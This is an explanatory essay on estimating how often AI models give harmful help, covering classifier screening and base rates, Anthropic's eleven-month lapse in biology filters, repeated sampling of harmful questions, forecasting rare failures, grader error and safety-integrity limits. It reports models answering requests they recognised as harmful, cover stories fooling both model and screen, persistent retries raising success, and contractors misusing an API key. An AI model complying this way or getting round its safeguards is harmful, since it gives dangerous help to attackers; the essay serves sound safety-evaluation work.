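| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

The true q for self-assessment depends on what Anthropic counts as harm. It could be near the top of the table if the categories include ordinary scams and spam, but it is probably near the bottom or below it for biological weapons alone. If the 1% were instead the share of flags that are wrong, and one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, Claude would wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 1.3 million. That would be remarkable for a system that misses 22% of the harmful ones.

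A failure rate calculated over the flagged conversations is therefore diluted again. Suppose Claude gives harmful help in 5% of the 78 flagged conversations that are harmful, or about four. Dividing by all 10,077 flagged conversations gives 0.04%, about 130 times lower than 5%. A company could accurately call this its failure rate on suspicious conversations, even though nearly all of them would be harmless.

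The failure rate over flagged conversations also changes whenever the company adjusts the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such a change to a different system, the real-time biology filter. Anthropic redrew the line between allowed and blocked content and retrained the filter, which now triggers on many fewer harmless biology questions. Anthropic checked that it still generally triggers on harmful requests and on dual-use research, which can serve both medicine and weapons. If a similar change halved the false alarms in the example, the failure rate over flagged conversations would double to 0.08%, although Claude answered every request as before.

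A test with few harmless prompts can easily miss this problem. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear warheads, spent a year testing Claude and drew up a list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to train and test the classifier on synthetic prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. If the test included 300 harmless prompts, the rule of three implies that the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations. OpenAI gave a similar warning about detecting rare signs of mental distress.

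The usual solution is to check flagged conversations a second time. In October 2024, on the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing severe risks), Anthropic published a plan for a small, cheap model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more advanced one. In the example, the second model would read about 10,000 conversations instead of a million. If it kept all 78 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, 178 flags would remain and 44% of them would be right. The 1% rate is probably too optimistic, because the harmless conversations that the first model wrongly flagged are the confusing ones. If the second model wrongly flagged 10% of them, only 7% of the remaining flags would be right.

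A second check can also discard real cases. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), reviews Anthropic's results for the monitors that watch what Claude does inside the company. A second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. Anthropic's staff then read around 50 of the remaining cases a week. Those monitors look for misbehavior by Claude, not by users, so the numbers may not carry over to self-assessment. If they did, and the second stage discarded half of the true cases, the example would end with 39 harmful conversations and 54 false alarms. Reviewers could read all 93 in a day or two but would never see the other 61 harmful conversations.

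### The conversations that a screen misses

If reviewers read every flag and discard all the false alarms without error, they are left with the 78 harmful conversations that Claude caught. If they find that 5% of the replies fail, that rate is correct for those 78 conversations but can still be far too low as an estimate of r for harmful requests in general.

If Claude fails on 50% of the 22 conversations that it missed, it produces 11 more failures. Together with the 3.9 expected among the caught ones, that makes 14.9 failures in 100 harmful conversations. The true rate is about 15%, three times the measured rate. The general formula is

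r = R·(failure rate on caught conversations) + (1−R)·(failure rate on missed conversations)

The table keeps the rate on caught conversations at 5%.

| Failure rate on missed conversations | True r if the screen catches 78% | True r if the screen catches 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 14.9% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 10.7% |

The bottom row is useful because it doesn't depend on a guess about the missed conversations. If a company published its recall along with its measured failure rate, readers could calculate a ceiling on r. That ceiling would be only as accurate as the recall figure. If the more compute-intensive classifier misses a fifth of harmful conversations, self-assessment really catches only 62%, and the ceiling rises from 26% to 41%.

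The bias arises because Claude probably fails more often in the conversations the screen misses than in those it catches. A disguise that fools the screen is likely to fool the model too, and here both are Claude. If Claude has helped with a question about growing a pathogen because the user said it was for a novel, the same story may well fool it when it screens the conversation a moment later. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around its safeguards.

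Claude reads its own reply before judging, which should help in some cases. Models can also recognize a harmful request and answer it anyway. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 forum post, reports tests in which general-purpose models, when simply asked whether a question was harmful, largely outperformed commercial products built to detect misuse. But Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the queries it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. These models are old now, but the result still matters for self-assessment because Claude would flag the conversations where such failures happen, so Anthropic can count them.

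Anthropic could also partly measure the failure rate on missed conversations. To calculate the 78%, it must have identified conversations that the more expensive classifier flagged and Claude didn't. Grading Claude's replies in those conversations would give the second term of the formula. Reading random unflagged conversations would turn up very few harmful ones, since in the example only one in 45,000 is harmful. Grading the flagged conversations would still leave out those that both classifiers miss. Anthropic has had this problem before, when its first search of its security test records missed a fourth break-in.

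The assessments record whether Claude refused, so Anthropic could quickly publish Claude's refusal rate in high-priority conversations. That rate would be only a rough guide to r, because Claude can answer a worrying question without giving any dangerous detail, which isn't a failure, and can also make an error by refusing a harmless request.

### Eleven months without biology filters

The second exercise began with a mistake. Anthropic pays outside workers to talk to its models and rate the replies, and it trains the models on this feedback. In a risk report published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) attributes this to a setting intended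 only for internal use, which had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The only way to find suspicious conversations afterwards was to go back to the raw transcripts.

About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every human message in the transcripts.

| Transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged as high risk | Number |
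|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms | 757 |
| From red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the model to test it | 378 |
| All others | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 of the other conversations and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

The 133 million are exchanges, but the 62 are transcripts, each of which may contain several exchanges. Dividing 62 by 133 million gives one in 2.1 million, which is therefore not necessarily the share of transcripts. If the average transcript had five exchanges, the share would be one in 429,000. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) uses the French word for "exchanges" for both figures.

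Either number estimates q for this group of people. Sonnet 5 scanned their requests, not Claude's replies, so the numbers give no information about r.

The low q is unsurprising because the contractors were at work, their conversations were mostly short, and presumably few of them had any interest in pathogens. Vetting probably contributed little. Outside vendors did it, and Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors could not have stopped even what Clubic calls a low-level malicious actor. Anthropic added in a footnote that such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

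Some contractors were willing to break rules. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few of them had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives direct access to a model. They had used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was unreleased at the time and ran without the blocking biology filters for about two weeks. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

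The 133 million exchanges came from 50,000 people, so an estimate of how many people want help with a weapon has a sample size of 50,000. If none of those people wanted such help, the rule of three puts the true share below about one in 17,000. A service with 10 million users could then still have up to 600 people who want such help, even if its users are no more likely to want it than Anthropic's contractors.

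This also assumes that the scan would have found anyone who asked. If it catches 78% of harmful transcripts, the chance that it would miss two is about 5%, so there was probably at most one harmful transcript. If it catches only 20% because malicious people disguise their requests, it would have about the same chance of missing 13.

Requests from real attackers could also be hidden among the red-teaming transcripts. The Next Web notes that an attacker would only have needed a job as a red-teamer, and someone with that job could ask for weapon instructions without arousing suspicion. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. Even if all 30 were innocent, by the rule of three up to about 10% of the group, or 38 transcripts, might not be.

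Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably did not raise the risk of real harm. This seems reasonable, and it follows from the small size of q alone. Few people could have received dangerous help if hardly anyone asked for it, however readily Claude would have given it. It is therefore right to consider all traffic when answering this question.

The same review can't show how Claude treats attackers because it found no clearly malicious requests. The measured r would be zero failures divided by zero requests, which is undefined.

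Anthropic was more worried about the mistake than about these particular conversations. It wrote that, having found this gap, it now thinks there are more likely to be others it doesn't know about. It also raised its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, because the earlier report had not considered the feedback platforms. A filter can't catch anything in traffic it doesn't process. If self-assessment catches 94% of high-priority conversations where it runs but covers only 90% of them, an invented figure, it catches 85% overall. People who want dangerous help also have a reason to look for the part it doesn't cover.

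*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WHDH, describes a worrying biology request from Anthropic's September report on misuse. A Claude user wanted help with a grant application for research that would change how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request. Anthropic said such work could certainly lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous, so the stakes were clearly high and the user's intent uncertain. Anthropic's report collects the most notable cases rather than typical ones, so it gives no estimate of q for ordinary users.

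The 378 red-teaming transcripts may be the best evidence about r from the eleven months. The red-teamers were trying to get dangerous biology out of Claude while the filters were off, so Claude's own refusals were the main protection. Grading all 378 would show how often the model fails without its filters. If 19 of them contained harmful help, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. The sample would leave out attacks that Sonnet 5 failed to recognize, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic could look for those missed attacks in its records of red-teaming sessions. If the records listed 500 biology attacks, the scan would have caught 76% of them, and Anthropic could grade the other 122.

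## Asking a model the same harmful question thousands of times

If Anthropic graded its red-teaming transcripts and found harmful help in 5% of them, that conditional failure rate would be an average. Claude might give harmful help one time in 20 whatever the question, or it might always help with one question in 20 and never with the others. A chatbot picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal on one try and instructions on the next. Testers can't distinguish the two cases by collecting one answer per question.

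### 10,000 answers to each of 313 questions

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open models, which anyone can download and run, on 313 openly harmful questions from a public benchmark. Each model first answered every question once, always choosing its most likely next word. It then gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, and an automated judge scored them all.

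| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, single answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to five of the 313 questions with one try at each. With 10,000 tries at each, it gave at least one harmful answer to almost three-quarters of them.

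More sampling also changed which model looked safer. In a smaller test with 100 of the questions and 100 answers to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the questions and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to 17%. After 1,000 answers per question, Llama's percentage was higher than Qwen's. Qwen apparently fails fairly often on a limited set of questions, while Llama fails rarely on a much larger set, so which model is safer depends on how often people ask.

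The 74.0% is the share of harmful questions that Llama answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries, not the chance that someone who asks one gets help. A question that produced one harmful answer counts the same as a question that produced 5,000. One person is unlikely to ask the same question 10,000 times, but a large service may receive a common question that often from different people. The other 26% of questions aren't necessarily safe. By the rule of three, a question with no harmful answer in 10,000 tries could still have a failure rate of up to 0.03%.

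### Rates per answer, per query and per person

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability r each time, it refuses k times in a row with probability (1−r)^k. The chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is therefore

1 − (1−r)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, the chance that it gives at least one in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes that the chance is the same on every attempt and that the attempts are independent, so a refusal on one doesn't make a refusal on the next more likely.

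Three different rates are easy to confuse here:

- The rate per answer is the share of all answers that are harmful. This is r.
- The rate per query counts each question once, and is the share of questions that produced at least one harmful answer in k attempts.
- The rate per persistent user is the share of people who got at least one harmful answer in all their attempts.

The rate per answer doesn't determine the other two. The table below shows the share of questions on which a person would succeed by repeating the question, for three invented models that each have an r of 1%.

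| How the failures are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One question in 10 fails 10% of the time, the others never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One question in 100 always fails, the others never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Putting the average r into the formula gives the top row, which is the worst case for people who repeat one question. The curve 1 − (1−r)^k bends downwards as r rises, so when failure rates vary between questions, applying the formula to each question and averaging the results gives a lower number than applying it to the average r. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that applying the formula to an average generally gives a different result from applying it to the individual requests.

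Real failure rates vary a great deal from prompt to prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) sampled Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. Going from 5 answers per prompt to 150 barely changed the share of unsafe answers, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but it doubled the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer, from 771 (14%) to 1,554 (27%). If every prompt had a failure rate of 7.5%, the formula would predict 32% after 5 answers and practically 100% after 150. The failures were much more concentrated than that, with unsafe answers making up more than a quarter of all answers to the 1,554 prompts that failed at least once.

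The number of attempts per person matters too. In the running example, 10,000 harmful requests with an r of 1% produce 100 harmful answers. If 10,000 people ask once each, about 100 people get help, or 1% of those who asked. If 100 people ask 100 times each, the formula gives about 63 people, or 63% of those who asked. At the same rate per answer, persistence greatly raises each person's chance of success but lowers the number of people who get help, because some receive it more than once. Those repeats add little harm when they contain the same dangerous instructions, but a person in crisis can suffer from every bad reply.

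Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. If a user repeats a question within one conversation, the earlier refusals stay in the model's context and may make it keep refusing. A user who learns from the refusals may do better with each attempt, in which case the formula would underestimate the risk. Someone who asks 100 times also gives the company 100 chances to notice and close the account. If a monitor caught 5% of attempts at random, it would catch that person 99% of the time, but a monitor that misses a request once will probably miss it again.

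### Estimating a rate of one in 10,000

Finding a failure that occurs in one answer in 10,000 takes about 10,000 answers per question, and measuring its rate well takes many more. The 313-question test used importance sampling to reduce the number. The answers came from an altered copy of each model that refuses less often, and each harmful answer was weighted by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the copy.

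Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. Out of 500 answers, 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The original's estimated failure rate is therefore 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 answers on average to find one failure. Reweighting risky conversations in a stratified sample uses the same idea, but here the oversampling is among answers to one question.

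The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The match is less certain for the rarest failures, because brute force is imprecise there. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison left out questions for which brute force found no harmful answers. One of the estimates for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was about one in 200 billion. That is too rare to check by sampling, and far below one in 200,000, the lowest rate OpenAI's deployment simulation can measure.

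A question's estimated failure rate also depends heavily on its wording. The researchers had another AI model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 questions, and some of these shifted the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For each of 100 questions, they then collected 100 answers to the paraphrase with the highest estimated rate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these questions, up from 11% with the original wording. Because the researchers chose the worst of 25 versions, the 61% doesn't describe what a typical user would see. But a benchmark with one wording of each question is a weak guide to how the model treats the question in general.

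Importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered copy of the model, needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, and sample more from unfinished answers that look likely to turn harmful. They identify those answers from the model's internal signals, so outsiders can't use this method on closed models either.

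### Forecasting the worst query at deployment

A developer can test thousands of questions before release, but users will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict how bad the worst of the untested questions will be. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

Jones and colleagues start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to that query shows the unwanted behavior. Their main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 AI-written queries about each. Sampling enough answers to all of them would have taken too much computation, so they calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

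The elicitation probabilities of most queries are tiny, and the largest ones carry most of the risk. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries above a given score, then

ln S = a × score + b

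On a plot of ln S against the score, the highest scores lie roughly on a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have a probability of at least 0.1%. The values of −ln p at these thresholds are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75. If the line continues, every further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75 again.

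| Number of queries | Expected elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 500,000, mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the raw versions of both. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are averaged on a logarithmic scale, then converted to factors.

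| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | about 50× | about 240× |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | about 6× | about 4,500× |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (one answer per query) | about 20× | about 330× |

The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. If the average error of 50× covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of the bell curve's. It is better for a safety forecast to be too high than too low, since underestimates would falsely reassure a developer.

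In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a keyword essential to the instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query's probability of producing such an answer would exceed 50%. Their forecasts were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

The method has never been tested in a real deployment. The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue but couldn't test that far. They also drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same source. Real users change what they ask as they learn what a model will do, and people who want harmful help have the most reason to do so.

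A later check in *Estimating Tail Risks* had a similar weakness. The paper used importance-sampling estimates for 30% of its 7,725 paraphrases to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. But with a random split, nearly every paraphrase in the 70% would have had other versions of the same question in the 30%, so the "unseen" queries would have closely resembled those used to make the predictions.

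### How the grader changes the result

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, and collected 100 answers to each without changing the wording or using any attack. When they had asked for only one answer to each request, all three automated graders found that no request had succeeded.

| Grader | Requests with at least one "successful" answer in 100 |
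|---|---|
| Keyword search that counts any answer without a refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, following written criteria for useful harmful help | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

The keyword search found a "success" for every request because it counted incoherent text that contained no refusal. For one type of attack elsewhere in the paper, the success rate was 96.0% according to the keyword search and 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B. The researchers read 50 of the answers to that attack and found that 31 only repeated the request.

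The 50% figure is probably the most useful of the automated results, since it is close to what the human reader found. Neither figure is precise, because the reader had no fixed criteria and, with 50 requests, the 95% interval for a rate of 50% is 36% to 64%. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy on this task.

Repeated sampling makes grading errors much more serious. Suppose a model always refuses, but the grader wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful. Over 100 answers, the chance of at least one wrong mark is 63%, the same as the formula gives for a model that really fails 1% of the time. A test of 10,000 answers per question needs a far better grader, because a false positive rate of just one in 10,000 would produce the same 63%.

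The judge's false alarms may have inflated the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the same test's results for Olmo-3-7B partly address this doubt. The judge found a harmful answer to only 17.9% of the questions for Olmo. If all of those were false alarms, spread evenly, the judge would be wrong about once in 50,000 answers. If it were equally reliable on Llama's answers, false alarms could account for only a small part of the 74.0%. However, Llama's answers may be harder to grade. The best check is for people to read the flagged answers, which is feasible because most questions have few of them.

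A grader needs a definition of failure, even if it makes no mistakes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses strict, medium and broad definitions, and converts its results under each into expected incidents per 100,000 queries.

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: harmful replies | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
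| Medium: also replies that fail to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Broad: also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

With three answers per prompt, the models had almost the same benchmark score, 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 2.5 to 11.4 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition of failure. Under the medium definition, the judge had to count a reply to a harmful prompt as a failure if it didn't explicitly refuse, even when the content was safe, so some of Gemma's extra 14,000 incidents may be harmless.

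The incident counts also apply only to queries like the test prompts, which all came from safety and security categories. If one query in 10,000 were like these, 100,000 ordinary queries would contain ten of them, and Gemma would average about half an incident under the strict definition instead of 5,361. Multiplying a rate from difficult prompts by all traffic is the mistake news outlets made with Google's AI Overviews.

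### What small open models show about frontier systems

None of these experiments tested a leading system from 2026. Most used open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters that answer a single message without reasoning first, and nothing outside the model checked the answers. Nguyen and colleagues say their results can't establish how deployed systems behave. The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues' tests of Claude, but Anthropic has replaced those models several times since.

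The percentages therefore shouldn't carry over. In the 313-question test alone, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%, and a company like OpenAI or Anthropic adds filters and account monitoring. Suppose a model fails on 1% of attempts and a filter blocks 99% of the harmful answers at random. The failure rate drops to 0.01%, and the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts drops from 63% to about 1%. Getting back to 63% would take 10,000 attempts.

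The weakness of single-answer tests does carry over to frontier models, because it comes from the arithmetic and from the model's random choice of words. Suppose a frontier model gives no harmful answer to 313 questions, each asked once. By the rule of three, its average rate of harmful answers could still be almost 1%. If that rate were spread evenly over the questions, a person who asked one of them 100 times would get a harmful answer up to 62% of the time. The result doesn't show that the model fails this often, but it doesn't rule it out.

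Developers could ask each harmful question thousands of times at modest expense. The 313-question test needed 3.13 million answers per model. At the small-model prices in *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, where 11,250 answers with grading cost $0.95, that would cost about $260. At a hundred times those prices, it would cost about $26,000. Importance sampling could cut the number of answers needed by a factor of ten or more.

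## Setting a limit per dangerous request

A developer can measure a model's conditional failure rate by asking it thousands of harmful questions, but the developer still needs a limit to compare that rate with. Engineers who design safety equipment for factories and pipelines have set such limits for decades.

### How engineers rate safety equipment

Their main reference is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's 1997 standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. According to Ladkin (2008), the British Health and Safety Executive uses it to judge whether a safety-critical system meets the English legal requirement to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

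The standard covers safety functions, which are protective actions such as closing a valve when pipeline pressure gets too high. A demand is an event that requires the action. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, describes two ways to rate a safety function. If demands come no more than once a year, engineers use the average probability that the function fails when a demand arrives. If demands come more often, or the function works continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour. Either number puts the function in one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most reliable.

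| Level | Up to one demand a year: probability of failing on demand | More than one demand a year, or continuous use: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 hours |

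There are two measures because failures lead to accidents in different ways. A valve that rarely has to close can be stuck for months without hurting anyone, and an engineer may find the fault in a routine test before the pressure rises. An accident needs both a fault and a demand, so its frequency is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failing on demand. In the textbook summary's example, a fire pump has a 2% chance of not starting and a 1% chance of breaking down in each hour it runs. A fire lasts three hours on average, so the pump fails in about 5% of fires. With one fire every 20 years, the pump fails during a fire about once in 400 years.

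If demands come constantly, the next one will probably arrive before anyone can repair the fault or shut the plant down. Almost every dangerous failure then causes an accident, so the number of dangerous failures per hour is close to the accident rate.

The two columns roughly agree at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A function that fails on one demand in 1,000 and receives one demand a year causes an accident every 1,000 years, or 8.8 million hours. In the right-hand column, the boundary is at 10 million hours.

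Engineers set the limit by dividing the accident rate that people can tolerate by the demand rate, which is how often the safety equipment is needed. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, from the equipment maker Omron, reprints the International Electrotechnical Commission's explanation of this calculation. If a plant needs its shutdown valve once in ten years and its owners tolerate one accident in 10,000 years, the valve may fail on at most one demand in 1,000.

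The standard measures failures per demand in one column and per hour in the other. Neither column divides failures by the number of things the plant did without trouble, so the standard has no equivalent of an all-traffic failure rate.

### The same division for a chatbot

Suppose an assistant receives 1 billion queries a day, 10,000 of them harmful, and a regulator tolerates at most 10 serious failures a day. That limits r, the failure rate per harmful request, to 0.1%, and p, the failure rate over all queries, to one in 100 million. Both limits permit the same 10 failures as long as the traffic stays the same and only harmful requests can produce serious failures.

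A limit on r, the failure rate on harmful queries, takes far fewer tests to check than a limit on p, the failure rate on all queries. By the rule of three, a developer can show that r is below 0.1% with 3,000 independent harmful tests and no failures. Showing that p is below one in 100 million takes 300 million random queries with no failures. Only about 3,000 of those would be harmful, so they would provide the same amount of evidence about harmful queries as the smaller test. The other 299,997,000 would show only that failures on harmless queries are rare. An automated grader that wrongly flagged one reply in a million would also produce 300 false alarms for someone to read. OpenAI's forecasts used hundreds of thousands of conversations, but a sample of 200,000 with no failures would give an upper bound on p 1,500 times the limit.

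The random sample does have the advantage that its harmful requests come from real users. Written test requests have to resemble those, and they also have to differ from one another, because 300 requests with ten small variations each would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 different ones.

A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass for models below the limit. A model with an r of exactly 0.1% would pass only 5% of the time, as intended, but a model with an r of 0.05% would pass only 22% of the time, and one with an r of 0.01% would pass 74% of the time. If the developer runs about 4,750 tests and allows one failure, the 0.1% model still passes 5% of the time, but the 0.01% model passes 92% of the time. The developer has to choose the rule in advance, because if it repeats the 3,000-question test with new questions until the model passes, a model at the limit has a 40% chance of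 passing within ten tries.

The SIL numbers don't transfer, because a dangerous failure in a factory can cause an explosion within minutes, while a harmful answer usually does nothing until somebody acts on it. At 10,000 harmful requests a day, the assistant faces about 417 demands an hour, so the standard would rate it by failures per hour. Ten failures a day is one every 2.4 hours, while even SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between failures. To reach SIL 1, the assistant could fail on no more than one harmful request in 42 million. The precedent is still useful for its method of turning a tolerable number of accidents into a limit per demand.

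### When traffic grows

The two limits stop agreeing as soon as the traffic changes.

| Traffic per day | Failures permitted if r must stay below 0.1% | Failures permitted if p must stay below 1 in 100 million | Value of r that the p limit permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion queries, 10,000 harmful | 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 billion queries, 100,000 harmful | 100 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 10 billion queries, 10,000 harmful | 10 | 100 | 1% |
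| 10 billion queries, 100,000 harmful | 100 | 100 | 0.1% |

The second row is the best argument for an all-traffic limit. When harmful requests rise tenfold, a developer that keeps r at 0.1% still meets its limit, but ten times as many people get dangerous help. Under the p limit, the developer would have to cut r to 0.01%.

The third row is the best argument against a p limit. When harmless traffic rises tenfold, the p limit lets the model help with one harmful request in 100 instead of one in 1,000. A developer can cause this growth without meaning to weaken the limit, for instance by adding the model to a search page or releasing a coding agent that sends hundreds of queries for one task. Companies generally expect harmless traffic to grow, so the problem in the third row is probably the more common one.

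Both problems disappear if the regulator sets a fixed number of allowed failures and recalculates the limit on r when the number of harmful requests changes. The limit is the allowed failures divided by the harmful requests, the same division that plant engineers make. At 100,000 harmful requests a day, the limit on r falls to 0.01%, and a failure-free test needs 30,000 questions. The method requires an estimate of how many harmful requests arrive, and those estimates depend on unreliable labels. If the true number is 30,000 a day instead of 10,000, a model that just meets the 0.1% limit fails 30 times a day instead of 10. A limit on p doesn't need this estimate, although somebody still has to find the failures.

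A developer has some control over how many criminals write to its model, although it can argue that it controls only how the model answers. The developer can reduce harmful requests by closing accounts and checking identities, and a model known for helping with such requests will attract more of them.

The analogy is weak in one respect: whether a fire starts doesn't depend on whether the pump is broken, but a person with a harmful request can keep changing it until the model complies. The International Electrotechnical Commission also warns, in Omron's reprint, that its multiplication holds only when the protective system is adequately independent of the equipment it protects. Suppose a model gives harmful help with 2% of harmful requests and a separate filter misses 5% of harmful replies. If the two fail independently, 0.1% get through, which just meets the limit. If the disguises that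 fool the model also fool the filter half the time, 1% get through, or 100 a day. The 3,000 tests should therefore go through the whole system rather than the model and the filter separately.

### How narrow to make the group

The 0.1% limit applies to all harmful requests, but the regulator could have chosen a wider or narrower set of requests. The table shows a hypothetical system with the same 1 billion queries a day. Each row covers a subset of the requests in the row above.

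| Conditioning set | Queries a day | Serious failures a day | Failure rate | Below 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | 1 billion | 8 | 0.0000008% | Yes |
| Sensitive topics, such as biology and hacking | 10 million | 8 | 0.00008% | Yes |
| Harmful intent | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% | Yes |
| Harmful intent, from people who keep trying | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | No |
| The same people's requests about weapons of mass destruction | 50 | 2 | 4% | No |

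This system meets both limits from the original example, failing eight times a day and on 0.08% of harmful requests. But it fails on persistent attackers' requests about 27 times as often as on other harmful requests, and it helps with one in 25 of the attackers' requests about the worst weapons.

The results for the smallest group are the least certain. If they came from a single day, two failures in 50 would give a 95% interval of 0.5% to 14%, though even the low end is above the limit. A developer can write 3,000 test requests for each group instead of waiting for traffic. But if it splits grave harms into ten kinds, tests each with 3,000 requests and allows no failures, a good model will often fail by chance. A model with an r of 0.01% on every kind would pass all ten tests only 5% of the time. Narrow groups therefore need larger tests that allow a few failures.

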